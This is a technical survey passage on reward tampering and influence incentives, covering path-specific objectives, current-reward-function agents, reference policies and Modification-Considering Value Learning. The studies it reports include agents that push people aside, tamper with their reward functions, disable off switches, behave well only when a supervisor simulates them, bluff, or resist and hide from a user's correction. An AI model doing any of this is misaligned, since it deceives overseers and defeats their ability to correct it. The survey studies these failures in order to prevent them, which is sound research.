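| Policy baseline | $\bar z\sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ |
| State baseline | $\bar z\sim\hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ |
| Fixed state | $\bar z=z_t$ |
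| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $\bar z\sim p_{\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ |

The policy baseline, which they consider the most principled, uses a trusted reference policy $\bar\pi$. The designers simulate how the delicate state would develop from the current state if $\bar\pi$ chose the actions. For any policy $\pi$, the distribution after $n$ steps is

$$p_\pi(z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)=\sum_{\mathbf a,\mathbf s,\mathbf z}\;\prod_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\pi(a_k\mid s_k,z_k)\,p(s_{k+1},z_{k+1}\mid s_k,z_k,a_k).$$

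The product gives the probability of one course of events, and the sum adds up every course that ends in the same delicate state.

A state baseline replaces the simulation with a rule $\hat p$ for how the delicate state tends to change. It suits designers who know, for example, how quickly tastes usually shift but cannot model everything that shifts them. The fixed-state method assumes the state does not change, so it requires only a record of the current value. It works best when the designers expect little change.

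The table's last row replaces the reference policy with the agent's own policy $\pi$. If the delicate state then follows the agent's actual actions, the objective is that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the control incentive returns. To prevent this, $\bar z$ must not depend on the current action, even indirectly. It also should not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that learning converges would no longer apply.

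Every method assumes that the designers can draw the causal diagram, decide what belongs in the delicate state and observe enough of it. Deciding what belongs in the delicate state is an ethical choice as well as a technical one. Experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so estimating them requires a simulator or further assumptions.

### The barging example

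Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is always open, but the ice cream melts on the way. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
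| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Person stays in the river, reward 0 |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state method, so it evaluates every plan as though the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, barging earns 0 and leaves the short path blocked, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the designers used a reference policy that barged, this protection would disappear.

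The researchers also calculate an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for barging. Designers would not have this figure in a real application, because the method is meant for states they cannot write a reward for.

| Agent | Behaviour | Actual return | Return with the person held on the path | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | n.a. | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
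| Path-specific, acts at random with probability 0.1 | Adapts to the person's position | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. The person's current position is then "in the river", so the fixed-state method holds it there at the next decision, and the agent takes the short path for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers will often want this flexibility, since the agent responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. By the oracle's scoring, taking the short path after an accident gives 10 − 11 = −1, and the long path would give 1 − 11 = −10.

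However, the agent benefits from its own accident, and the objective gives it no reason to pull the person out or take more care around people. If accidents were common, it would keep collecting the larger reward. This is acceptable only if the person's position is stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

### The content-recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues run their larger experiment in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. At each step, the simulation draws a batch of 10 users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. The network receives a reward of 1 for each click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulation draws them more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate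 and loyalty as robust because they think a site may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change people's tastes.

The networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts them a little at a time to predict clicks better. Every ten steps, a further procedure called population-based training copies the best-scoring networks over the worst. It can therefore favour networks whose users have become loyal and predictable. The path-specific versions change the score that decides which networks survive, by calculating it with substitute preferences:

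- The fixed-state version uses the users' initial preferences.
- The policy baseline simulates how preferences would have developed if a uniformly random policy had chosen the articles.
- The state baseline assumes that each user's favourite article type becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step.

After 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 random seeds, all three versions showed less preference drift than ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as the researchers had intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

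Krueger and co-authors had proposed a different remedy, context-swapping, which moves the networks to new environments at every step so that they do not benefit from the changes they cause. It reduced drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. It also acted as a regulariser, keeping the networks from fitting too closely to particular data, which eventually made them more accurate. An accurate recommender shows users their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those preferences, so context-swapping led to more drift in the end.

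Even a random policy caused some preference drift, because users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The environment is therefore unstable, and removing the control incentive slowed the drift but did not stop it. The random policy was also the reference for the policy baseline, so preferences drifted in the reference world too. The researchers could not say how much drift was acceptable, because they did not know which preferences users ought to have.

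The experiment shows only that changing the objective can weaken one cause of preference drift with little downside, in a simulation whose rules the designers know exactly. The three baselines gave such similar results that the experiment provides little basis for choosing among them.

### Taylor's proposal and the earlier schemes

The idea of ignoring one causal route goes back to a post by Jessica Taylor, who was formalising a suggestion of Chris Olah's. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, considers an action $A$, an outcome $C$ with utility $U(C)$, and a channel $B$ that the agent should ignore. For example, $C$ might be the amount of reward the agent receives and $B$ the source code of the program that determines it. If $d$ and $d'$ are probability distributions over actions, the value of $d'$ given $d$ is

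$$v_d(d')=\mathbb E\,[U(C)],\qquad A\sim d,\;A'\sim d',\;B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

One action, $A$, determines the channel, and a separately drawn action, $A'$, determines everything else. A distribution is optimal if it maximises this value when $d$ is set to that same distribution, so the agent's own behaviour is the standard of comparison.

In Taylor's example, an agent can shut down at once, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips, or destroy the button and make 9. If it makes 10, people press the button. While the button is unpressed, utility equals the number of paperclips. If the button has been pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for making paperclips. An ordinary agent destroys the button, which gives it a utility of 9.

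Taylor's agent has no such incentive, but no single action is optimal for it. If it always made 10 paperclips, people would press the button, and it would then do better to shut down. If it always shut down, the button would stay unpressed, and it would do better to make paperclips. It therefore does each half the time. It expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0, because people press the button exactly when it makes paperclips.

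A fixed default action avoids this circularity. If the default is to shut down immediately, the objective treats the button as unpressed, so the agent makes 10 paperclips and leaves the button alone. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, proposes making the channel artificially independent of the agent's action, but notes that this still requires an implicit distribution over actions.

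A commenter on Taylor's post raised a different difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides whether people will press the button, and the agent sees the result before it acts. Taylor's objective samples the button's state independently of the toss, so the agent ignores useful evidence about something it cannot influence. Farquhar and colleagues' baselines start from the current state, so they would reflect a toss already recorded there. Their framework also covers many time steps, whereas Taylor tried a ten-step version of the game and could not find a self-consistent rule that stopped the agent from making more paperclips after somebody had pressed the button.

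Farquhar and colleagues use the framework to bring together several other proposals. In 2020, Uesato and co-authors proposed decoupled approval, which gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it takes. Everitt and colleagues suggested learning a model of a user's preferences and then freezing it, so that the agent has no incentive to change the user's preferences. Similarly, a current-reward-function agent scores predicted futures with the reward function it has now.

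| Proposal | Part treated as delicate | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's ignored channel | Any chosen variable | A separately drawn action, mostly in one-step decisions |
| Counterfactual reward functions and uninfluenceable learning | Reward function | Policy baseline |
| Current-reward-function agents | Reward function | Fixed state |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | Fixed state |
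| Decoupled approval | Mechanism that generates the reward | Policy baseline with the agent's own policy, sampled separately |
| Context-swapping | No part singled out | A reused pool of environments that drift apart |

Decoupled approval uses the same reference policy as ordinary reinforcement learning but draws a separate action from it, so the agent's actual action does not determine the feedback. Context-swapping fits the framework less well. It returns to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so it weakens the control incentive but does not remove it.

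The comparison also reveals an unstated assumption in the earlier proposals. Each only removes the incentive to interfere with something, so each assumes that the thing can withstand behaviour not meant to affect it.

### Later tests and objections

An objective that ignores every effect through a channel also ignores the good ones. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2023) tested this in two one-step games. They used a definition that Ward and co-authors had developed, under which an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other has a false belief that the agent does not share.

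In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and its opponent, who sees only that choice, attacks if the signaller retreats. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Always defending gives an average of 2.9, while the honest policy of always taking the suitable action gives 2.8, so an ordinary agent learns to bluff when it is weak. If the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's decision is removed, only the payoff of 1 matters, and the agent learns to take the suitable action, which is honest in this game because it happens to reveal the signaller's type.

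In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to another player, who bets on the number. The signaller usually earns utility when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the other player. All its utility depends on influencing the bet, so the path-specific agent has nothing to learn from.

Sahbane and colleagues found that shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. Shielding checks each new policy for deception against a safe reference policy and rejects the deceptive ones. Their check runs through every possible setting of the game, which may be infeasible for larger problems.

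The same limitation matters for shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat Taylor's proposal as a path-specific objective in which the agent prepares for a shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes. This objective also gives the agent a reason to avoid building other agents that would refuse to shut down, but no incentive to give people the information they need to decide well. They prove that such an agent can still be safe to instruct, but they have to assume, among other things, that people will ask it to shut down whenever they should. The objective thus permits an honest report that leads a user to correct a goal, but the agent gains nothing through the correction itself.

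Ignoring a channel can also remove a useful restraint. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for settings in which people's preferences change. It classes Farquhar and colleagues' approach with objectives that score events by the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. In one of its examples, clickbait earns more reward at first but leaves users disillusioned and harder to please. An ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, because the agent would lose reward later. An agent that scores the future by the preferences users would have had without clickbait does not count that loss, so it keeps serving clickbait.

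Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. If left alone, he would keep the ambition without pursuing it. An agent that scores events by the preferences he would have if left alone pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it. His change in outlook is a side effect that the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent.

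These examples are constructed, with reward values chosen to make the point, so they do not show how often such failures would occur. They do give reason to doubt that side effects are milder than deliberate influence. Carroll and colleagues add that stability is hard to assess in practice. They count a system as having an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy changes people's preferences relative to inaction, even when the change does not help the system earn reward.

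## Agents that judge the future by their current reward function

A current-reward-function agent predicts where a plan would lead and scores every step of the prediction with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. Unlike an agent that uses a counterfactual reward function, it doesn't have to estimate what would have happened under a reference policy. In the terms of path-specific objectives, this approach is the fixed-state method, with the reward function as the delicate state.

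### Self-modifying agents

The idea comes from work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change any part of its own source code, including its reward function, but only after proving the change will increase its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering. His solution was to have the machine judge every rewrite by the utility function it has before the rewrite. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard similarly proved that agents do not change their utility functions if they modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement.

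*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops Hibbard's condition and compares three ways of valuing the future. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface that has a bug. A certain command replaces the agent's utility function, which rewards winning, with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It issues the command because a utility of 1 at every step gives the highest possible total. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but assumes that its later actions will follow its current policy, even if it modifies itself. The command makes no difference to its calculations, so it may or may not issue the command. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function, but it foresees that its later actions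 will serve whatever function it has by then. It does not issue the command, because an agent that always gets a utility of 1 has no reason to play well.

The 2016 paper proves that an optimal realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. The proof does not cover tampering with the function's input, so the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

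### The objective

Let $k$ be the present time step and $m$ the last step of the episode. A standard agent chooses its action at step $k$ to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

while a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The parameters $\Theta_k$ are already in place when the agent picks $A_k$, so its action cannot affect them.

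The agent must be able to compute the reward its current reward function would give to a hypothetical state. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually can't do this because it sees only the reward for the state it has reached. Everitt and colleagues expect most algorithms that plan with a predictive model to be fairly easy to convert, and algorithms without one to be harder.

They nevertheless trained an agent without a predictive model in the gridworld where pushing words around changes the rules. It learned separate estimates for rocks in the goal area and for diamonds, and maximised whichever one its current reward function specified. It did not move the reward word, and it collected less reward than the standard agent but was much better at gathering diamonds. The initial reward function in this gridworld was correct, so the experiment does not show how such an agent behaves when its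 function needs correcting.

### Inconsistency over time

The present step $k$ moves forward as the agent acts, so the agent may pursue a different objective at each step. Suppose its reward function rewards rocks at first and diamonds later. The agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Each action is sensible under the current reward function, but the whole sequence is wasteful under either function. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by how they handle it.

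A TI-considering agent, the later name for the realistic agent, predicts how changes to its reward function would affect its later actions. It plans backwards from the last step, finding the best action under each reward function it might have by then. It can have an incentive along the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$, where its current reward function determines $R_3$. The agent can therefore gain by preserving that function, so that its later actions serve its current objective. It has no reason to resist changes that leave those actions equally good by the current function, such as doubling every reward.

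A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function will determine all its later actions, even though those actions will actually follow whatever reward function it has at the time. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents. Planning is simpler this way, because the agent searches for the best policy under one fixed reward function and doesn't have to predict how that function will change. In the diagram of this objective, no path leads from the later reward parameters to a reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence them.

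The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, whose starting reward function wrongly rewards rocks, separates the two. The agent starts with a wall to its right and the user's tile directly below, so walking around the user takes two extra moves.

The TI-considering agent takes the detour. If it visited the user, it would later put only the diamond in the goal area, which is worth −1 per step by the starting function. If it avoids the user, it can bring in both rocks for 2 per step, which soon makes up for the delay. It also avoids the parameter tiles. If it stepped once on the diamond tile, it would later bring in all three objects, for only 2 − 1 = 1 per step by the starting function.

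The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to collect rocks, but it assumes that it will go on collecting them whatever the user does. It therefore gains nothing from the detour and takes the shorter route over the user's tile. The user corrects the reward function, and from the next step the agent tries to gather the diamond, as the designers intended.

This success depends on the layout of the board. If the user stood a few squares to one side, the TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to visit the user and would collect the rocks. If a parameter tile lay on the agent's shortest route, it would step on the tile just as readily.

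### The three assumptions

The claims about both agents assume that the reward function is private to the agent and that it rewards only states, regardless of which reward function is in force at the time. The counterfactual agent relies on these two assumptions as well. The claims about the TI-considering agent also require the counterfactual agent's remaining assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how states change.

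If others can read the agent's reward function, changing it may bring benefits even as measured by the current function. For example, another robot might help push rocks only if the agent's function also rewarded diamonds. Both agents could then gain by changing the function. The TI-ignoring agent plans as though its later actions will not take account of later reward functions, so it sees no benefit in any information in those functions. Its reward function therefore does not need to be uninformative.

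### A comparison with an unchanging reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation also relies on a reference world, one in which the reward function stays as it is now, but it doesn't need a reference policy to produce that world. In the gridworld, a reference policy of standing still from now on would leave the parameters unchanged, so a counterfactual agent using that policy would score plans with the same function. The two methods differ when the function would change without the agent's involvement. If the user intends to correct the function in an hour, the counterfactual agent would take that correction into account when scoring plans, while a current-reward-function agent would score them with the function as it is now.

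This standard cannot distinguish a user's correction from tampering, because both change the current reward function. The TI-considering agent resists both, while the TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to them. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Neither agent has a reason to report a scratched floor so that the user can correct its goals, and the TI-considering agent may have a reason to hide the scratch.

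The 2016 paper lists two further problems for realistic agents. If designers want the agent to learn its utility function over time, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. If they make it explore by trying unfamiliar actions, it may remove that behavior too, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

The same issues arise with a frozen model of a user's preferences. If the designers never replace the model, its mistakes are permanent. If they replace it from time to time and the agent plans as though each version will last, the agent is TI-ignoring.

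Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers may build a TI-ignoring agent unintentionally. Someone who wants an agent to learn the intended reward function might have it make a best guess from the data so far and score every simulated future with that guess. To plan for its own learning, the agent would have to consider what it would learn in each of those futures.

### Combining indifference with counterfactual learning

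A counterfactual agent can prepare for corrections to its reward function. While it is uncertain which function it will end up with, it may take more care to avoid side effects that some possible functions would penalise. However, it may ignore a correction people make only in the actual world. A TI-ignoring agent follows every correction once it takes effect, but never prepares for one.

Everitt and colleagues propose to combine these strengths by separating the reward function from the process that updates it. The agent would learn its reward function by a counterfactual or other uninfluenceable method. It would also plan as though nobody will replace the learning process, so it would have no reason to prevent a replacement. If the learning process causes problems, the user can install one that always returns the implemented reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring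 agent and accepts whatever corrections the user makes.

The user therefore has a remedy if the reference policy proves to be a poor choice. But the agent is equally indifferent to a replacement made by an intruder or one it causes by accident, so the designers must protect the learning process by other means. They must also maintain the user's access to it, because the agent has no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues only outline the combination and leave turning their design principles into practical algorithms to later work.

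### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

An agent may ignore interference or plan around it simply because of how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a related problem in which something changes the agent's actions rather than its rewards. For example, a supervisor may override a dangerous move. They compared four algorithms:

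- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. It therefore assumes that the agent will be free to take that best action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, so it also leaves out the supervisor.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually took place, including any override. The agent learns to avoid states in which overrides lower its reward.
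- Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, and can find any way around the supervisor that pays.

Langlois and Everitt proved that the first two algorithms converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions, as long as training keeps visiting every state and action. Earlier researchers had suggested that on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, adapt to interference and off-policy algorithms ignore it. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores interference.

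In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, with the same result every time. They also used two gridworlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

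| Algorithm | Behaviour in the oversight task | Reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality, try to exploit the flaw and are caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behave well when simulated, then exploit the flaw in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

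The rewards apply when the agent's choice takes effect. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the other setting so that it explores both.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they reveal the flaw to the supervisor. However, no algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. To get both results with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa, designers must decide which disturbances count as modified actions and which as ordinary events in the environment. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the causal diagram to show that the agent observes the state, but not the modification, when it decides.

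Based on these results, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents and that some forms of Sarsa may produce TI-considering ones. The experiments do not test this directly, because they did not involve changing a reward function.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that uses its current values to decide which experiences to learn from. Like a TI-considering agent, it predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current values. Unlike methods that keep a policy close to a known safe one, it does not need a reference policy, but it does need some initial data without tampering or other unwanted exploits.

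The system has a reward model, $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, $Q_\theta$, which estimates the total reward that will follow. It stores the experiences it learns from in a replay buffer. Each experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The system handles each new experience as follows.

1. If the reward is close to what $R_\psi$ predicted, the system adds the experience to the buffer without further checks.
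2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy learns from the existing buffer, the other from the buffer plus the new experience.
3. It simulates both resulting policies from the same starting states for $n$ steps and scores each simulation as
$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^tR_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^nQ_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$
The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Both policies get their scores from the networks as they were before the copies were trained.
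4. If the policy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well on average, the system adds the experience to the buffer. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

If each average score is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's true return under the intended reward function, the difference between two scores is off by at most $2\epsilon$. The system then rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and accepts any that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. The strength of this guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's current estimates are, and the researchers do not claim that $\epsilon$ will be small in general.

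They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs for each. For the gridworlds, the initial data came from versions without the exploit. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely trigger the exploit. The last column of the table shows results for a simpler alternative, in which the agent accepts every experience but learns from the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", an agent trained on the true reward.

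| Task | Exploit | Does the frozen reward model match the oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5 for an action that interferes with moving a box upwards | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Yes |
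| Reacher | Holding a robot arm in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 | Yes |
| Ant | Running with hard impacts triggers a false sensor reading that adds reward | Yes, though one run collapsed |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground does the same | Yes |

The ordinary learning algorithms ended up using the exploits. Modification-Considering Value Learning performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks, but the frozen reward model also did so in five, which suggests that much of the benefit came from good initial data.

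Absent Supervisor gives the clearest evidence that checking experiences helps. With the frozen model, nine of the ten runs did worse than the oracle's worst run. The comparison in Tomato Watering is less fair, because the checking procedure used a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort. In the Ant run that collapsed, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, so the predicted reward rose far above what the agent could achieve.

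The method has to predict the effects of learning well in advance. In Box Moving, a version that compared policies before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent the exploit. By the time the policy changed, the value function and the reward model already favoured the new behaviour. The full method used 5,000 training steps for each prediction in the standard gridworld setup. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm.

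Nearly all the tests also used the true rules of the environment to simulate the two policies. A learned model of the environment worked as well in Box Moving, but the researchers did not try one in the other tasks. The system also became less consistent at detecting the exploit in Absent Supervisor when they increased the number of supervisors shown from one to ten, a purely visual change.

The method can accept a new source of reward that does not conflict with what the agent already values. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the extra reward of 5 did not interfere with moving the box upwards, it rejected nothing and learned the best policy. Correcting a mistaken reward function is harder. Suppose the initial data taught an agent to value rocks, and the user then began to reward diamonds instead. A policy that learned from the new rewards would collect diamonds and score lower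 under the current estimates, so the system would discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences.

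## How the reference policy decides what counts as tampering

An agent that judges every change by its present values will tend to keep those values, including the mistaken ones. A reference policy gives the designers a standard outside the agent. An influence counts against the agent when it moves the reward function away from what it would have been under the reference policy. A user's correction is legitimate if it would also have happened under that policy.

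In symbols, let $\Theta_t(\pi)$ be the parameters of the implemented reward function at time $t$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Let $\Theta_t(\bar\pi;b)$ be the parameters at the same moment if the reference policy $\bar\pi$ had taken over at the branch time $b$. The agent's influence counts against it when

$$\Theta_t(\pi)\neq\Theta_t(\bar\pi;b).$$

What counts as tampering depends on the choice of variable to protect (here the reward parameters), reference policy and branch time. Some schemes ignore any gain to the agent from a deviation, while others penalize the deviation.

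When chance plays a part, designers can compare single runs or probabilities. Carroll and colleagues compare probabilities. They argue that any claim that a system influenced a person needs a baseline, and they use the natural reward evolution, the probability distribution over the person's successive reward functions if the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. This test would miss the swap in Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, but a comparison of single runs would detect it.

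The choice of protected variable matters as much as the choice of reference policy. In the recommendation experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty. If they had also protected loyalty, winning loyal users through good service would have counted as improper influence. Carroll and colleagues' reward parameters stand for a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. If designers protect all of that, telling someone a new fact may count as influence even if their goals stay the same.

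### The same conduct under different reference policies

For the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Everitt and colleagues consider a reference policy that goes to the user and stays there. The results below for a policy that never leaves its starting square are derived from their rules, but they did not publish this case. Nobody changes the parameters under this policy, so the parameters keep their starting values of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The table compares the final parameters.

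| What the agent does | Final rock and diamond parameters | Deviation if the reference visits the user? | Deviation if the reference stays put? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, avoids the parameter tiles | −1, +1 | No | Yes |
| Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | +1, −1 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the user, steps once on the diamond tile | +1, +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the user, steps once on each parameter tile | −1, +1 | No | Yes |

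Changing the reference policy reverses the results for the visit and the detour. If the reference policy stays put, an agent that dodges the user's correction leaves the reward function the same as under the reference, while an agent that accepts the correction makes it deviate. Under the designers' own conditions, every row except the first is tampering, so the reference that visits the user misclassifies one row and the reference that stays put misclassifies two.

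A counterfactual agent with the stationary reference would bring both rocks to the goal area, scoring 2 per step by its counterfactual reward function and −2 by the intended one. It would not need to avoid the user, whose tile lies on its shortest route. It could cross the tile, trigger the correction and keep collecting rocks, because the correction would not have happened in the reference world.

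The career gridworld shows the same dependence in numbers. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, and the money is to the north and the stethoscope to the south. Armstrong and colleagues give the result for a reference policy that asks the mother. The other two rows are derived from their reward functions.

| Reference policy | Counterfactual reward function | Score for going north | Score for going south | Agent's choice |
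|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | $R_B$ | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | −0.1 | North |
| Asks the father | $R_D$ | −0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | South |
| Asks nobody | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | North |

The 4.9 in the last row is only nominal, because taking the money is worth 9.9 if the banker's function is correct and −0.1 if the doctor's is.

The parents' opinions, the board and the original learning process are the same in every row. All three counterfactual processes are uninfluenceable, so the designers cannot use that property to decide which parent to trust. If they pick the father, the agent gives up a reward of 9.9 that the mother would have endorsed, even though it reasons correctly.

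### Candidate reference policies

Inaction is the most common reference policy, and Armstrong and colleagues use it in their envelope example. Its appeal is that any difference between the world where the agent acts and the world where it does nothing must come from the agent. Everitt and colleagues argue similarly for a policy with minimal influence on the reward function, because the results of such a policy may be a good guide to what an unmanipulated user wants.

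An inactive reference permits the changes people would make unaided, but any correction the agent prompts counts as a deviation, even one that follows an honest report. If the cleaning robot had stayed in its box, its owner would not have heard about the scratches from it and might not have noticed them. Inaction can also mean either that nobody ever deploys the system or that the system runs but always chooses an action with no effect. The difference matters because a robot sitting motionless in the hallway may lead its owner to change its instructions, which would not happen if nobody had bought it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence when it is.

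A pure learning policy gathers the information on which the reward function depends and does nothing else. Going to the user in the gridworld, walking to the mother, and having the concert robot check everybody's ID are all close to this. A policy aimed only at learning favours no particular answer, so it has no incentive to push people towards one. It might be dangerous or tiresome in practice, but it never has to run because it serves only as a reference.

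If the reference policy is a learning policy that asks people questions, a correction they give in response is legitimate, even if they would never have volunteered it. The standard then depends on how the policy asks. If it would press people until they answered, what they would say under pressure determines the counterfactual reward function. The agent could then pursue a goal that only coercion would have produced, without coercing anyone itself.

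A random policy is a suitable reference for systems that cannot sensibly do nothing. A recommender that shows no articles gives users nothing to react to, but one that picks articles at random gives them material without selecting it for a purpose. Farquhar and colleagues used a uniformly random recommender as their policy baseline in this kind of setting. This standard permits any changes in users that result from seeing randomly chosen articles.

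A reference policy that acts randomly can lead to different behavior than one that does nothing. If both parents in the career gridworld would say "doctor" and the reference policy picks one at random to ask, the answer is "doctor" either way, so the counterfactual agent goes south for the stethoscope. With a reference policy that asks nobody, the agent would go north for the money. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, however, a reference policy that moves randomly would sometimes step on the parameter tiles. The reference world would then contain reward functions that no person had chosen, and the agent would treat them as legitimate.

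Designers could also use a person, or an honest assistant, as the reference. Farquhar and colleagues require only a trustworthy default policy, so either could qualify. An honest assistant would report the scratches, so the reference world would include the report and the owner's correction, and the robot's silence would count as the deviation. This matches the ordinary view of the case better than inaction does, but it requires a more detailed description of the reference policy, because the designers must decide what the assistant would notice, how much it would volunteer and how hard it would argue.

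The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper suggests training a weak policy in an isolated simulation. Such a policy could do enough ordinary work to attract useful feedback while lacking the skill to manipulate people. The standard permits the corrections that ordinary, somewhat clumsy work would provoke. However, the designers must already know where the fool is in that paper's gridworld to keep the policy away from it.

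Other methods take the reference from the agent itself, either its present policy, as in decoupled approval, or an earlier version of it.

### Branch time

The same reference policy can lead to opposite tasks, depending on when it takes over. Suppose the policy is to stay put on the rocks-and-diamonds board, and the agent has just crossed the user's tile. If the reference policy took over at the start of the episode, the parameters in the reference world still reward rocks. If it takes over now, the reference world starts with the corrected parameters, which reward diamonds.

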